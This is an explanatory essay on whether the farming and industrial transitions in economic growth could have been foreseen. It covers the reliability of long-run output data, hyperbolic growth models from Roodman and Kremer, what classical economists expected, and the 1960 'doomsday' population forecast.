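# Whether transitions in economic growth can be foreseen or only recognised in retrospect

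## What were the great transitions in growth, and what counts as foreseeing one?

Economic growth is the increase over time in how much people produce. For nearly all of human history it was too slow for anyone to notice in a lifetime. It has sped up greatly at least twice, first after people took up farming, from around 10,000 BCE, and again with the industrial revolution, which began in Britain in the second half of the eighteenth century. A transition is a lasting change from one typical rate of growth to a much faster one. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, describes both transitions as "hardly foreseen" and considers whether growth might speed up again, most plausibly because of artificial intelligence. Whether anyone could have foreseen the first two depends partly on what growth looked like before each one, and the record of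 that is much less reliable than the usual charts suggest.

### Foraging, farming and industry

The broadest measure of the economy is gross world product (GWP), the value of everything the world produces in a year, adjusted for inflation. Its growth rate is the percentage by which it rises in a year. Its doubling time in years is roughly 70 divided by that percentage, so GWP doubles in about 70 years at 1% growth and 700 years at 0.1%. Doubling times are easier to grasp than growth rates for the distant past, when growth rates were tiny.

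Roodman's series for GWP runs from 1 million BCE to 2019, in dollars of 1990. The doubling times below follow from it by arithmetic.

| Period | GWP at start and end (billion $) | Average doubling time (years) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000–10,000 BCE | 0.05 to 1.60 | 198,000 |
| 10,000–5000 BCE | 1.60 to 2.02 | 14,900 |
| 5000 BCE–1 CE | 2.02 to 78.4 | 950 |
| 1–1000 CE | 78.4 to 120 | 1,630 |
| 1000–1500 | 120 to 274 | 420 |
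| 1500–1700 | 274 to 397 | 370 |
| 1700–1820 | 397 to 741 | 130 |
| 1820–1950 | 741 to 5,318 | 46 |
| 1950–2019 | 5,318 to 73,640 | 18 |

On these figures, foragers took almost a million years to double world output five times. From 5000 BCE to 1700 CE, when most people lived by farming, output doubled about every 880 years on average. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, got similar doubling times by fitting a few periods of steady growth to a related series: 224,000 years for foraging and 909 for farming. Population alone followed much the same pattern. Newberry, in *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history?*, finds essentially no sustained growth among hunter-gatherers, typical growth of about 0.1% a year between 10,000 BCE and 1750, and about 1% a year since.

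The number of transitions depends on whether one measures total output, as GWP does, or output per person. Newberry sees two transitions in the history of population but only one, the industrial revolution, in the history of income per head. The usual explanation goes back to Thomas Malthus. Better techniques raised incomes for a while, but higher incomes let more children survive, and incomes fell back as the larger population divided the same land. The textbook chapter *The Reality of Economic Growth* puts the average living standard in 1800 at no more than twice that of the year 1, while population rose more than fivefold. Farming therefore greatly increased the population but made hardly anyone richer, so it does not appear as a transition in income per head.

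The dates are uncertain too, particularly for farming. In Roodman's figures, output barely grew for the first 5,000 years after the conventional starting date. *Millets, dogs, pigs and permanent settlement*, a study of Neolithic northern China, notes that domesticating crops usually took millennia, as did coming to rely on them over wild food. Genetic evidence suggests an earlier start. In *An earlier revolution*, Leonardi, Barbujani and Manica (2017) used modern genomes to estimate the past population sizes of the ancestors of today's food producers and foragers. The food producers' ancestors were already more numerous 20,000 years ago, well before anyone farmed, and their lead widened around 12,000 to 10,000 years ago, at or just before the start of food production. The first transition therefore has no agreed starting point from which to measure how early someone foresaw it or how late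 they noticed it.

Prehistoric forager populations may have grown quickly and crashed many times, even if we can see only their near-zero average growth. The growth rates that archaeologists infer for them are orders of magnitude below those that ethnographers and historians have recorded among recent foragers. Tallavaara and Jørgensen (2020), in *Why are population growth rate estimates of past and present hunter–gatherers so different?*, attribute the gap to archaeological evidence that is too coarse to show real population dynamics.

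### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

A single formula, which Roodman uses in a slightly more elaborate form, covers the main ways of describing this record:

growth rate = s × (size)^B

Here "size" is GWP or population, s is a constant that sets the overall pace, and B measures how strongly the growth rate depends on size. If B is 0, the growth rate is constant, so growth is exponential and the doubling time is fixed. If B is 1, the growth rate is proportional to size, so each time size doubles, the percentage growth rate also doubles and the next doubling takes half as long.

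Suppose an economy of size 1 takes 800 years to double for the first time.

| Size reached | B = 0: years for this doubling | B = 0: total years | B = 1: years for this doubling | B = 1: total years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 800 | 800 | 800 | 800 |
| 4 | 800 | 1,600 | 400 | 1,200 |
| 8 | 800 | 2,400 | 200 | 1,400 |
| 16 | 800 | 3,200 | 100 | 1,500 |
| 32 | 800 | 4,000 | 50 | 1,550 |
| 64 | 800 | 4,800 | 25 | 1,575 |

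With B at 1, the total approaches 1,600 years but never passes it, however many doublings are added. The curve therefore reaches infinity at a finite date. The same happens for any B above 0. At B = 0.5, each doubling takes about 71% as long as the one before, and the total approaches about 2,730 years. No real economy can become infinite, so the formula must stop holding before that date, though it may still describe earlier growth quite well.

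The value of B affects whether the transitions were foreseeable. If growth was exponential within each period and then jumped, total output before a jump would have given little or no sign of it. If B was above 0 throughout, growth was already speeding up long before 1700, and an observer with good figures could have projected the speed-up. Roodman estimates B at about 0.55 for GWP since 10,000 BCE. Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, examined several premodern datasets and found very little support for a long-standing acceleration. A one-off change around the industrial revolution fitted them at least as well.

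Some of this disagreement arises because writers use "hyperbolic" in two senses. Garfinkel mostly tests the narrower claim that the growth rate is proportional to size, which is B = 1. Roodman replied in a comment on Garfinkel's post that the important question is whether B is above 0 at all, since a value between 0 and 1 still sends the curve to infinity in finite time. The wider sense, any B above 0, is more useful here because even a small positive B would have left a trace in earlier growth.

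### Where the ancient figures come from

Nobody measured world output before modern times, and most long-run estimates of it draw on the same few sources. The population figures before 1500 come largely from the *Atlas of World Population History*, which Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones published in 1978. The figures for income per head come from Angus Maddison, an economic historian whose estimates reach back to 1 CE. *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.* (De Long 1998) was the first to extend estimates of output back a million years.

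De Long's early output figures depend heavily on population data. Between the early nineteenth century and the Second World War, world population grew faster when income per head was higher. Each extra percentage point of yearly population growth went with about $1,165 more income per head. De Long assumed that the same relationship had held in earlier ages and used it to estimate income per head from population growth. His estimate is therefore about $117 higher for a century in which population grew by 0.1% a year than for a century with no growth. He then multiplied income per head by population to estimate output.

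Roodman objects that this relationship comes from an era when the world was leaving the Malthusian pattern, while De Long applied it to an era when that pattern dominated. De Long's results also differ from Maddison's. De Long has income per head rising from $404 to $494 between 1 and 1000 CE, while Maddison has it falling from $467 to $453. Roodman's own series sets income per head at $400 a year, Maddison's figure for bare subsistence, for 10,000 BCE and earlier. It uses Maddison's values for 1, 1000 and 1500 CE and fills the gaps by making income rise and fall with population. Roodman points out that this makes world income per head fall between 1300 and 1400, because population fell, even though average income in Europe probably rose after the Black Death.

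The shortcut is defensible because, as Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), a plain-language companion to the technical paper, explains, most people lived barely above subsistence until 1800, so growth in output was mostly growth in population. But the output figures cannot serve as a check on the population figures, because any error in population carries over into output.

Estimates of early populations may be very wrong. McEvedy and Jones conceded that they had occasionally "pulled numbers out of the sky." Newberry notes that they based their estimate for the time before 10,000 BCE partly on how densely gorillas live today. They also defended their total for 1 CE partly by saying that it fit an exponentially rising curve better, so anyone who fits a growth curve to their numbers will recover some of that assumption. Garfinkel traced one widely used set of estimates, for 10,000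 to 400 BCE, to a single speculative paragraph in a book from decades earlier. Other population series mostly agree with these, but their compilers copied and adjusted one another's figures, so the agreement doesn't show that the estimates are correct, as De Long pointed out in 1998.

HYDE, a database of past population and land use that relies heavily on the *Atlas*, gives estimated error ranges for its totals. Newberry reports these as 1% for the year 2000, 25% for 1700, 75% for 1 CE and 95% for 10,000 BCE, though Roodman gives 100% for the earliest date. The ranges rest partly on the compilers' judgement. Errors this large can make a growth rate very uncertain. Roodman uses 168 million people for 1 CE, and a 75% error either way allows anything from 42 to 294 million. If the population in the year 1000 was 265 million, the low figure implies that it had doubled about every 380 years, while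 the high figure implies that it had shrunk.

Even for the industrial period, growth estimates depend on judgement. De Long reckoned that about three-quarters of world spending in the 1990s went on kinds of goods that did not exist in 1800, so he multiplied growth since 1800 by an extra factor of four, an adjustment he called somewhat arbitrary. With it, output doubled about every 25 years between 1800 and 2000, rather than every 34. Introducing a reprint of the paper, Equitable Growth's *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.–Present* (2014), De Long said his thinking on a number of issues had since changed.

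None of this puts the transitions in much doubt. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* finds that growth rates in De Long's data span five orders of magnitude, far more than errors of this kind could produce. Even if the population a million years ago was a tenth of the usual estimate, foragers' output still took more than 100,000 years to double. But the data cannot show whether growth was already picking up in the centuries before each transition, which a forecaster would have needed to know.

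### Four meanings of foresight

Anticipation means saying before a transition begins that it will come, when it will come or how large it will be. Detection means recognising from the evidence of the time that a transition has already begun. A person can manage one of these four achievements and fail at the rest.

1. Knowing that a transition will come. This is the weakest kind of anticipation, since someone who predicts faster growth and gives no date can always say that it has not happened yet.
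2. Knowing when. How much precision this takes depends on the pace of events. An error of a century is small beside a doubling time of 880 years, but it would cover most of the early industrial revolution.
3. Knowing how much faster growth will be. In Roodman's figures the doubling time under farming was more than 200 times shorter than under foraging, and the doubling time since 1950 is about 50 times shorter than under farming. Somebody could have dated the industrial revolution correctly and still missed its size by a wide margin.
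4. Noticing a transition once it is under way. World output grew by about 0.2% a year between 1500 and 1700 and by about 0.5% a year between 1700 and 1820. After twenty years at the faster rate, output would have been only about 7% higher than at the slower one, and nobody was adding it up.

Whether people foresaw a transition is also a separate question from whether it could have been predicted from the data. No one in 1700 had a series for gross world product. Economists today can fit a model only to data from before some past date and compare its forecast with what followed. This tests whether the information needed to predict the transition existed, but it doesn't show that anyone alive then could have used it. Later sections answer these questions separately, beginning with what people at the time expected.

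## Did people at the time see the transitions coming?

The people who first took up farming left no record of what they expected, and their crops changed too slowly for anyone to see much difference in a lifetime. Economists, poets and foreign visitors wrote at length about industrialisation in Britain as it happened. Many of them noticed the new machines and towns, but few expected incomes to keep rising, and the leading economists of the period had good reasons to think they would not.

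### How slowly farming arrived

The ear of a wild wheat or barley plant breaks apart when it ripens and scatters its seed, while the ear of a domesticated plant stays whole until someone threshes it. Archaeologists can usually tell the two apart in ancient remains because natural shedding leaves a smooth scar and threshing leaves a rough one. Using such remains, Fuller, Denham and colleagues (2014) found in *Convergent evolution and parallelism in plant domestication* that the cereals of Asia and the Near East took at least 2,000 to 2,500 years to shift to ears that stay whole. If the share of plants with such ears rose from almost none to almost all, it grew by an average of about one percentage point every 25 years. Seeds also grew larger, in most crops by 20% to 60% in thickness or breadth. Even a 60% increase, spread evenly over 2,000 years, comes to about 0.6% in 25 years, which no farmer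 could have seen.

These changes came at different times. In the Near East, according to *Developmental plasticity under human management shaped cereal evolution prior to domestication* (2026), larger grains appear at many sites from between 9700 and 8700 BCE, but ears that stay whole became dominant only between 7500 and 6300 BCE. Economies based on farming often came later still. In eastern North America, as Fuller and colleagues note, people had domesticated several seed crops by 4,000 years ago but relied more on wild nuts for another 2,000 years. In north-western Peru, the first irrigation ditches came about 2,000 years after the first crops. Someone who noticed that the plants had changed would still have lived much too early to see a society that depended on them.

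Not everyone accepts that domestication was slow. Spengler, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Seeking consensus on the domestication concept*, describe scholars moving over the past decade towards the view that it was slow and unintended, but find no consensus and think it unclear how much early farmers understood of what was happening to their crops. Peleg, Abbo and Gopher (2022), in *When half is more than the whole*, dispute the main evidence for slowness. Wheat needs mutations in two related genes before its whole ear stays intact. With only one mutation, the top of the ear shatters and the bottom does not, so a single plant can leave both smooth and rough scars. This makes the proportion of rough scars at a site a poor guide to how far domestication had gone. Peleg and colleagues also cite an older study of einkorn, an early wheat, which concluded that domestication could have taken as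 little as 20 to 200 years.

If the faster estimate is right, some farmers may have watched their wheat change, and may even have bred it on purpose, but they would have had no sign of the economic transition. Output in the farming era doubled about every 880 years, which is growth of about 2% in 25 years, and the difference between good and bad harvests would have hidden that completely. A farmer can try to improve next year's crop without any idea that farming will one day support cities. Spengler and colleagues remark that people rarely look further ahead than a human generation.

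### What the classical economists expected

Britain's economists were in a much better position because they had prices, tax records and trade figures, and several of them thought hard about where growth would lead. Adam Smith's *Wealth of Nations* (1776) describes a nation growing steadily richer through trade and the division of labour. Smith thought this growth would end once a country had acquired the "full complement of riches" that its soil, climate and position allowed, and that both wages and profits would then be low.

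Wrigley (2003) explains in *The Quest for the Industrial Revolution* that Smith had evidence for this from interest rates. As a country makes more good investments, fewer remain, and borrowers will pay less interest. The Dutch government could borrow at 2% and the English government at 3%, while rates in Scotland and France were higher than in England. Smith concluded that Holland was close to its limit and that England was heading the same way but had further to go.

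Malthus argued in 1798 that wages could not stay above subsistence for long. David Ricardo (1817) traced the limit to land. As population grows, farmers must take up poorer land or work existing land harder, and each extra worker adds less food than the one before. Wages and profits suffer, while the owners of good land collect higher rents. John Stuart Mill extended the argument to industry in *Principles of Political Economy* (1848). Manufacturers' raw materials also came from the land, so they too would eventually take more and more labour to produce, though Mill saw some grounds for hope.

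The table below compares these expectations, and one of Karl Marx's, with what followed. The incomes for 1820 and 1870 are Angus Maddison's estimates in 1990 dollars, as quoted by Wrigley, and the population figure is Wrigley's. The fifteenfold rise comes from McCloskey (2008), in *The Industrial Revolution*, and the figures for rents and wages are also McCloskey's.

| Economist | Expectation | What followed |
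|---|---|---|
| Smith, 1776 | Moderate growth, then a standstill at the limit set by land and position | British income per head is now at least fifteen times its level in 1700 |
| Malthus, 1798 | Growing numbers would push wages back towards subsistence | England's population grew by up to 1.7% a year, yet output per head did not fall |
| Ricardo, 1817 | Landlords would take the gains from growth | Rents fell from about 17% of national income in 1801 to about 8% in 1861 |
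| Mill, 1848 | Scarce land would eventually make manufacturing costlier too | UK income per head rose from $1,707 in 1820 to $3,191 in 1870 |
| Marx, 1848 | Workers would not share in the gains | Real wages rose by about 15% within 10 to 15 years and 80% within 50 |

McCloskey thinks people neither foresaw these events nor understood them as they happened, particularly between 1780 and 1860. McCloskey credits Daniel Defoe with anticipating, early in the eighteenth century, the larger foreign trade and busier workshops that Britain had by 1780, but Defoe was expecting more of what he could already see. The classical economists also expected more of the same, and McCloskey thinks they imagined income per head doubling or tripling at most, for instance as the Scottish Highlands caught up with Holland.

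Their mistake took a long time to show. UK income per head rose by 87% between 1820 and 1870, just short of doubling. Somebody checking the forecasts in 1870 would have found Ricardo wrong about rents, but could not have ruled out a ceiling on income per head at two or three times the old level. The growth of the following century ruled out such a ceiling.

### Why a limit was a reasonable forecast

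Wrigley defends the classical economists, arguing that they reasoned correctly about the kind of economy everyone before them had lived in. He calls it an organic economy, one that gets nearly all its food, materials and energy from plants and animals. Food, wool, leather, timber, fodder for horses and oxen, firewood for heating and charcoal for smelting iron all competed for the same land. Growth therefore became harder as it continued, because raising more sheep left less land for grain, and smelting more iron required more woodland, which left less land for everything else.

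The underlying limit was how much sunlight plants can capture, which is less than half of one percent of what reaches them. Wrigley estimates that plants could have given the United Kingdom at most the energy equivalent of about 40 million tons of coal a year, and people could not use much of that because other living things consumed it first. Ricardo did not know about photosynthesis, but he was right that the limit was a law of nature.

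Past experience also suggested that growth would end. *The Industrial Revolution as the Escape from the Malthusian Trap* (Komlos 2003) describes a series of European expansions that each ended badly. The medieval expansion ended in hunger and plague in the fourteenth century, and the sixteenth-century one ended in the crisis of the seventeenth. The Dutch case was more recent and more worrying. By 1700, 34% of the Dutch population lived in towns of at least 5,000 people, a larger share than England reached by 1800, and Dutch industry had cheap fuel from peat. Growth still stopped, and by 1800 the urban share had fallen to about 30%. An economist in 1776 could see that prosperous trading nations normally stopped growing, and nothing in the record suggested that England would be an exception.

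Coal removed the premise that an economy must live on the energy its plants capture each year. Land was still in fixed supply, and farming it more intensively still brought diminishing returns, but fuel no longer had to be grown on it. Wrigley cites an estimate that burning one ton of coal a year frees about one hectare that would otherwise have to grow firewood. Britain was mining more than 20 million tons a year in the early nineteenth century, so by that estimate coal supplied as much fuel as some 20 million hectares of woodland, nearly the whole area of Great Britain.

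In an article for VoxEU, an economics website, Wrigley gives estimates of energy use in England and Wales over three centuries. The shares below are calculated from these estimates.

| Period | Energy used per year (thousand terajoules) | Share from coal |
|---|---|---|
| 1561–70 | 65 | 11% |
| 1700–09 | 169 | 50% |
| 1750–59 | 231 | 61% |
| 1800–09 | 517 | 79% |
| 1850–59 | 1,835 | 92% |

The same figures weaken the defence a little, because coal was already the main source of energy a generation before Smith published. Part of his premise was therefore out of date when he relied on it. The coal trade was also prominent. By the end of the seventeenth century, shipping coal from the Tyne to London occupied about half the tonnage of the merchant fleet.

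But at that stage coal supplied only heat. Ploughing, hauling and most other work that needed motion still depended on muscle, and therefore on food and fodder. The steam engine removed that restriction, but early engines turned only a tiny part of their heat into useful work. Smith could reasonably have seen coal only as a cheap substitute for firewood. That excuse is weaker for Ricardo and weaker still for Mill, who worried about the productivity of land when coal already supplied roughly nine-tenths of the country's energy.

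The change was also hard to observe. Output per head grew by only about 0.35% a year between 1760 and 1831, on estimates that Wrigley accepts but other historians dispute. He finds it less remarkable that growth sped up than that it did not slow down, even though all earlier experience suggested it would.

### Noticing machines and expecting growth

For *Reconstructing the Industrial Revolution* (2004), Riello and O'Brien reviewed what historians have found in British testimony and read about 90 diaries and travel books by foreign visitors, mostly from 1815 to 1851. They conclude that few articulate Britons in the decades after the Napoleonic Wars understood that they were living through a change that mattered to the whole world. Famous people they list as seemingly unaware of it include Jane Austen, Wordsworth, Byron and Edmund Burke, as well as the economists Smith, Malthus and Ricardo.

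Geography is part of the explanation. Industry was concentrated in a few districts, while much of southern England, Wales, Scotland and Ireland looked little different from before. The governing class lived mostly in the countryside and spent the season in London or Bath. People also lacked basic facts. Until the first census in 1801, a sizeable minority of educated people believed that the population was static or falling, when it was growing quickly. After the censuses settled this, most of the elite hoped that the Empire would absorb the extra people. Only a few writers thought that machinery might support them at home.

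The changes were also less new than they look now. North (1981), in *The Industrial Revolution Reconsidered*, points out that Britain had a growing population, large towns and some large factories before the industrial revolution, and that steam engines had worked in coal mines for decades before James Watt improved them. The scale of the changes was new, but it took time to build up because old methods survived beside the new ones and often improved as well. Sailing ships still carried most of the world's bulk cargo in 1880, about a century after Watt's engine. In 1841, according to an estimate Komlos quotes, the modern sector still employed fewer than one in five British workers.

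Even so, many people noticed that things were changing. Patrick Colquhoun, a writer on Britain's wealth and resources, had some sense in 1814 that society was breaking with its past, as did the mill owner and reformer Robert Owen soon afterwards. The poet Robert Southey complained in 1819 that manufacturing produced physical and moral evil in proportion to the wealth it created. A less famous group of writers, including Edward Baines, Charles Babbage and George Porter, measured the nation's growing output and celebrated its lead in technology. Riello and O'Brien find that gloom greatly outweighed celebration from the 1820s to the 1840s. Most commentators saw smoke, slums and child labour, and feared that things would get worse.

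Foreign visitors were often quicker to see that Britain had become a new kind of place. The French socialist Flora Tristan described the terror of standing beside a 500-horsepower steam engine. Alexis de Tocqueville, approaching Manchester, counted thirty or forty factories on the hilltops. But visitors rarely wrote about more than what they saw. The economist Michel Chevalier complained at the time that foreigners marvelled at the ships, chimneys and gaslights but never asked where all the wealth had come from. The industrial spies who had been coming since the early eighteenth century mostly thought the secret lay in particular machines. Riello and O'Brien admit that their sample of travellers is not representative. It probably overstates how much the average foreigner noticed, since many of these visitors had gone out of their way to see factories.

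People could recognise that the machines were new without expecting growth to continue. A visitor who knew of every engine in Lancashire could still have agreed with Ricardo that rising rents would absorb the gains, or with Malthus that population growth would. To expect lasting growth, people also had to believe that nothing would use up the gains as they came.

The French philosopher Condorcet argued in his *Sketch for a Historical Picture of the Progress of the Human Mind*, written in hiding in 1793 and 1794, that growing knowledge would keep improving human life, including the yield of land and labour, without any fixed limit. Malthus named Condorcet in the title of his *Essay* as one of the writers he was answering, but Condorcet turned out to be nearer the truth on this point. Still, his prediction was a very weak form of anticipation. He gave no date or rate for the improvement, had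 little evidence from machines, and drew his confidence from the history of ideas rather than from any sign that an economy was growing faster.

Friedrich Engels and Marx came closest to recognising the transition from evidence. Engels described industrial Manchester in *The Condition of the Working Class in England* (1845). In 1848 he and Marx wrote, in a passage McCloskey calls prescient, that the bourgeoisie had created greater productive forces in scarcely a century than all earlier generations together. Wrigley writes in VoxEU that Marx's generation was the first to appreciate fully that output was rising fast and could be expected to go on doing so. By then the change had been under way for more than half a century. Marx recognised it but still failed to forecast its effects. He expected workers to gain nothing from it, but their wages soon began a long rise.

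### How the industrial revolution got its name

The phrase "industrial revolution" was in use before most people were aware that one was happening. In the 1770s a Frenchman wrote that a great revolution was under way in the commerce of Europe, but he was describing trade rather than industrialisation. Komlos takes this remark from the historian David Landes. The earliest user of the full phrase in Riello and O'Brien's list is a writer named Otto, in 1799. According to Komlos, contemporaries who noted that year that an industrial revolution had begun placed it in France.

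The phrase then spread among French, Belgian and German writers. Jean-Antoine Chaptal used it in 1819, Alphonse de Lamartine in 1836, Adolphe Blanqui in 1837 and Engels in the 1840s. In Britain it became popular only after the economic historian Arnold Toynbee lectured on the subject in 1880 and 1881. His lectures were published as a book in 1884. North observes that the phrase became popular there five decades after the events it describes are usually said to have ended.

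Even Toynbee thought the essence of the industrial revolution was that competition had replaced the medieval regulations on how people produced and distributed wealth. He did not define it by a faster rate of growth, as economists usually do now.

Toynbee's successors disagreed about whether the change had been sudden. Howe's *State versus Market in the early historiography of the Industrial Revolution* shows that their answers tended to match their views on trade policy. Supporters of free trade, such as Henry de Beltgens Gibbins, described an abrupt break when the old restrictions gave way to steam power and open markets. William Ashley and William Cunningham, who supported tariffs, described a long build-up that the state had fostered. Cunningham did accept that mechanisation between 1770 and 1840 had opened a new phase in world history, but after the First World War he still thought it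 unclear where that phase was leading.

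## Could earlier growth figures have predicted later changes?

Adam Smith had no figures for world population or output, but historians have since made rough estimates, so we can ask how well a forecaster would have done with them. The argument that later changes were predictable relies on hyperbolic growth, in which the percentage growth rate rises as the population or economy gets bigger. If growth has always worked like this, the industrial revolution was part of a single curve that had been steepening for thousands of years, and someone with good figures could have extended it. Three researchers tried this for world population in 1960, and the date they named has now passed. Roodman later fitted a model to output up to 1700 and compared its forecasts with what followed.

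### Why growth might speed up by itself

Animals and bacteria usually multiply more slowly as they become crowded, because they compete for the same food and space. People compete too, but they can also think, as Hart points out in *News just in* (2026), and they share their ideas. A loaf feeds only whoever eats it, but every farmer can copy a better way to plough without depriving the farmer who found it. The economist Simon Kuznets argued in 1960 that a larger population contains more people of exceptional ability, whose discoveries can benefit everyone.

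Michael Kremer, another economist, built a model on this idea in 1993. Its simplest version needs three assumptions.

1. Land is fixed, so extra workers add less and less. Output equals A × P^α, where A is the level of technology, P is population and α is a number between 0 and 1.
2. Population adjusts until income per person is back at subsistence, as Malthus argued. Each 1% improvement in technology therefore ends up supporting about 1/(1 − α)% more people.
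3. Everyone has the same small chance of a useful idea, and everyone can use it. Technology therefore improves at a rate of g × P, where g is a constant.

Together they give:

population growth rate = g/(1 − α) × P

This is the growth formula from the first section with B equal to 1. Suppose α is two-thirds, so that 1% better technology supports 3% more people, and suppose 100 million people improve technology by 0.03% a year. The population then grows by 0.09% a year. When it reaches 200 million, people have twice as many ideas, so technology improves by 0.06% a year and the population grows by 0.18%. The growth rate has doubled without any special event, such as the invention of the steam engine or a new form of government.

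Because the second assumption keeps everyone at subsistence, the model can produce accelerating population growth but not the rise in income per head that began in the nineteenth century.

Kremer tested the idea on estimates of world population going back a million years and, according to Roodman, put B at 1.03 or 1.22, depending on the version of the test. *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) reports a correlation of 0.9996 between a hyperbolic curve and more recent estimates of world population from 1 to 1973 CE, and 0.9978 for world output.

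Such correlations are weaker evidence than they sound. The large recent figures dominate them, so almost any curve that stays low for centuries and then shoots up will correlate well with the data. Forecasting later figures from earlier ones is a harder test.

### A forecast for 2026

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, published such a forecast in the journal *Science*. All three worked in the electrical engineering department of the University of Illinois. They reasoned that people who can communicate can combine against nature, much as players form a team, and that a bigger team might do better. They collected 24 estimates of world population since the time of Christ, leaving out any that seemed to copy another, and fitted this formula:

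population = 179 billion ÷ (2026.87 − year)^0.99

The exponent of 0.99 corresponds to a B of about 1.01, almost exactly Kremer's model. As the year approaches 2026.87, the number in brackets shrinks towards zero and the predicted population grows towards infinity. Each doubling takes about half the remaining time, so the formula predicted that the first doubling after 1960 would take about 34 years, the next 17 and the one after that 8. Its results differed from the historical estimates by about 7% on average.

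The table gives the formula's values for the start of each year. The actual figures are rounded United Nations estimates, except the last, which comes from *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (DeGeurin, 2026).

| Year | Growth per year in the formula | Population in the formula (billion) | Actual population (billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 1.5% | 2.79 | 3.0 |
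| 2000 | 3.7% | 6.88 | 6.1 |
| 2020 | 14% | 26.6 | 7.8 |
| 2026 | 114% | 205 | 8.3 |

The forecast did well for about three decades. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, notes that in 1994, halfway to the predicted date, population was ahead of the forecast. The historian Alan MacEachern, quoted by Gibbs (2026) in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, thinks the formula began to lose accuracy around 1993. Its estimate was only 13% too high in 2000, but by 2020 it was more than three times the actual population.

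Yet the population growth rate had peaked long before, in 1968 by Roodman's dating, at 2.1% a year. The formula gives only about 1.7% for that year, so population was growing faster than forecast and got ahead of the curve, which took decades to catch up. Someone who checked only the population totals would have found the forecast roughly right for 25 years after growth stopped accelerating.

Von Foerster and his co-authors also calculated that Charlemagne, with the evidence of his day, could have predicted the date of infinite population to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. But the date was wrong, and these margins measure only how far earlier fits would have differed from their own 1960 fit, with all the fits assuming the same curve. Charlemagne also had no estimates of world population to fit.

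"Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" also extends its population curve backwards. The curve gives an imaginable 200,000 or so people a million years ago, but it puts the first human being about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed. A formula can fit 2,000 years of data closely and still fail badly before or after that period.

### How falling birth rates broke the feedback

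Kremer's model describes a loop in which more people have more ideas, better ideas raise output, and higher output supports more people. The last step held for most of history because families with more food raised more children, but it failed in the twentieth century. Women worldwide averaged 4.97 children in the early 1950s and 2.47 in the late 2010s, according to United Nations figures that Roodman cites.

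Plotting growth against population shows the change clearly. *Models of the World human population growth* (2009) finds that the growth rate rose in a straight line with population, as it should when B is 1, until there were about 3 billion people, and then began to fall. Bradshaw et al. (2026) find that the positive relationship broke down during the 1950s, and that from 1962 growth slowed consistently as population rose. The forecast appeared in November 1960, just as the period in which its curve worked was ending, so the curve had been fitted to almost all of that period.

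People with higher incomes started having fewer children. One explanation, which Roodman takes from the economist Oded Galor, is that better technology made education more valuable, so parents had fewer children and spent more on each. If that is right, the loop undermined itself by producing the technology that gave parents a reason to have smaller families. A formula in which growth depends only on the number of people cannot represent this.

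A forecaster in 1960 had some evidence that population growth might slow. Bradshaw et al. find that richer regions entered the phase of slowing growth before poorer ones. The United States became much richer while its yearly population growth fell from 2.9% in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, though immigration affects both figures. Comparing rich countries with poor ones would have suggested that births fall as incomes rise. The 1960 formula added all the countries together, which hid this pattern.

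Growth in world output has slowed much less than growth in population. An economy can put its extra output into laboratories, schools and machines instead of larger families, which may also speed up growth. This is one reason Roodman prefers to study output, and economists ask whether AI could restore the feedback by doing the work of additional researchers.

### The joke in the date

The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs that the exact day was a joke, because 13 November was von Foerster's birthday. It is also a Friday in 2026. The fitted date of 2026.87 does fall in mid-November, but the paper gives a margin of 5.5 years either way, from May 2021 to May 2032. Roodman suspects that the authors chose the date informally and then fitted the rest of the formula around it.

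The margin of error matters more than the birthday. It measures how much the estimated date might move because the data points do not lie exactly on the curve. It is valid only if population keeps following the curve, which did not happen. If the process changes, even a correctly calculated margin does not limit how wrong the forecast can be.

The anniversary prompted much commentary, including Javier Birchenall's article in *Science* itself, *Demographic "doomsday" misses the mark* (2026). In *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, Rocha (2026) writes that the article credits the 1960 paper for its modelling and early successes and records its eventual failure, but overlooks how tongue-in-cheek the paper was. According to Rocha, who knew von Foerster and discussed the paper with him, von Foerster wanted to show that it is hopeless to assume a complex system will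 keep behaving as it has, and to persuade people to limit population growth before nature did.

The paper partly supports this reading. Its subtitle makes the forecast conditional on population continuing to grow as it had for two millennia. On the last page, the authors propose a "peoplo-stat" to hold population steady, which they say would mean roughly halving the birth rate, to a little over two children per family. Average family size later roughly halved. Cohen criticises von Foerster for not allowing for people choosing smaller families. This is a fair description of the formula, though the authors plainly hoped that birth rates would fall.

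Parts of their paper were serious, however. They wrote with considerable confidence that technology would keep people fed for at least three more generations. On that point they were more accurate than the many people who expected mass famine. Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, places the paper among the population fears of the 1960s, which peaked with the bestseller *The Population Bomb* in 1968.

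People still calculate such dates. Gizmodo reported on a 2026 model by a researcher named Zaccone in which population becomes infinite around 2078 if runaway growth returns, but not if present trends continue.

### What a forecast made in 1700 would have missed

Population was the wrong thing to extrapolate after 1960. Output may still have been the right thing to extrapolate before 1800. Roodman's model adds two terms to the simple growth formula:

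growth rate = s × (size)^B + δ + random shock

The constant δ covers steady gains or losses that do not depend on size, such as knowledge that people forget. The shocks stand for plagues, wars, lucky inventions and everything else the model leaves out. Their effects last. For example, a plague that shrinks the economy also reduces its capacity for new ideas, so growth stays slower for some time.

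Roodman illustrates the acceleration with an economy that starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology and produces one unit of output. Over a generation it invests enough to double all four. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, to 4. The economy can now invest four times as much, so it adds 4 units of each input. Each input rises from 2 units to 6, and output grows ninefold, to 36. Growth can keep accelerating even if ideas become harder to find, provided that the resources used to search for them grow fast enough.

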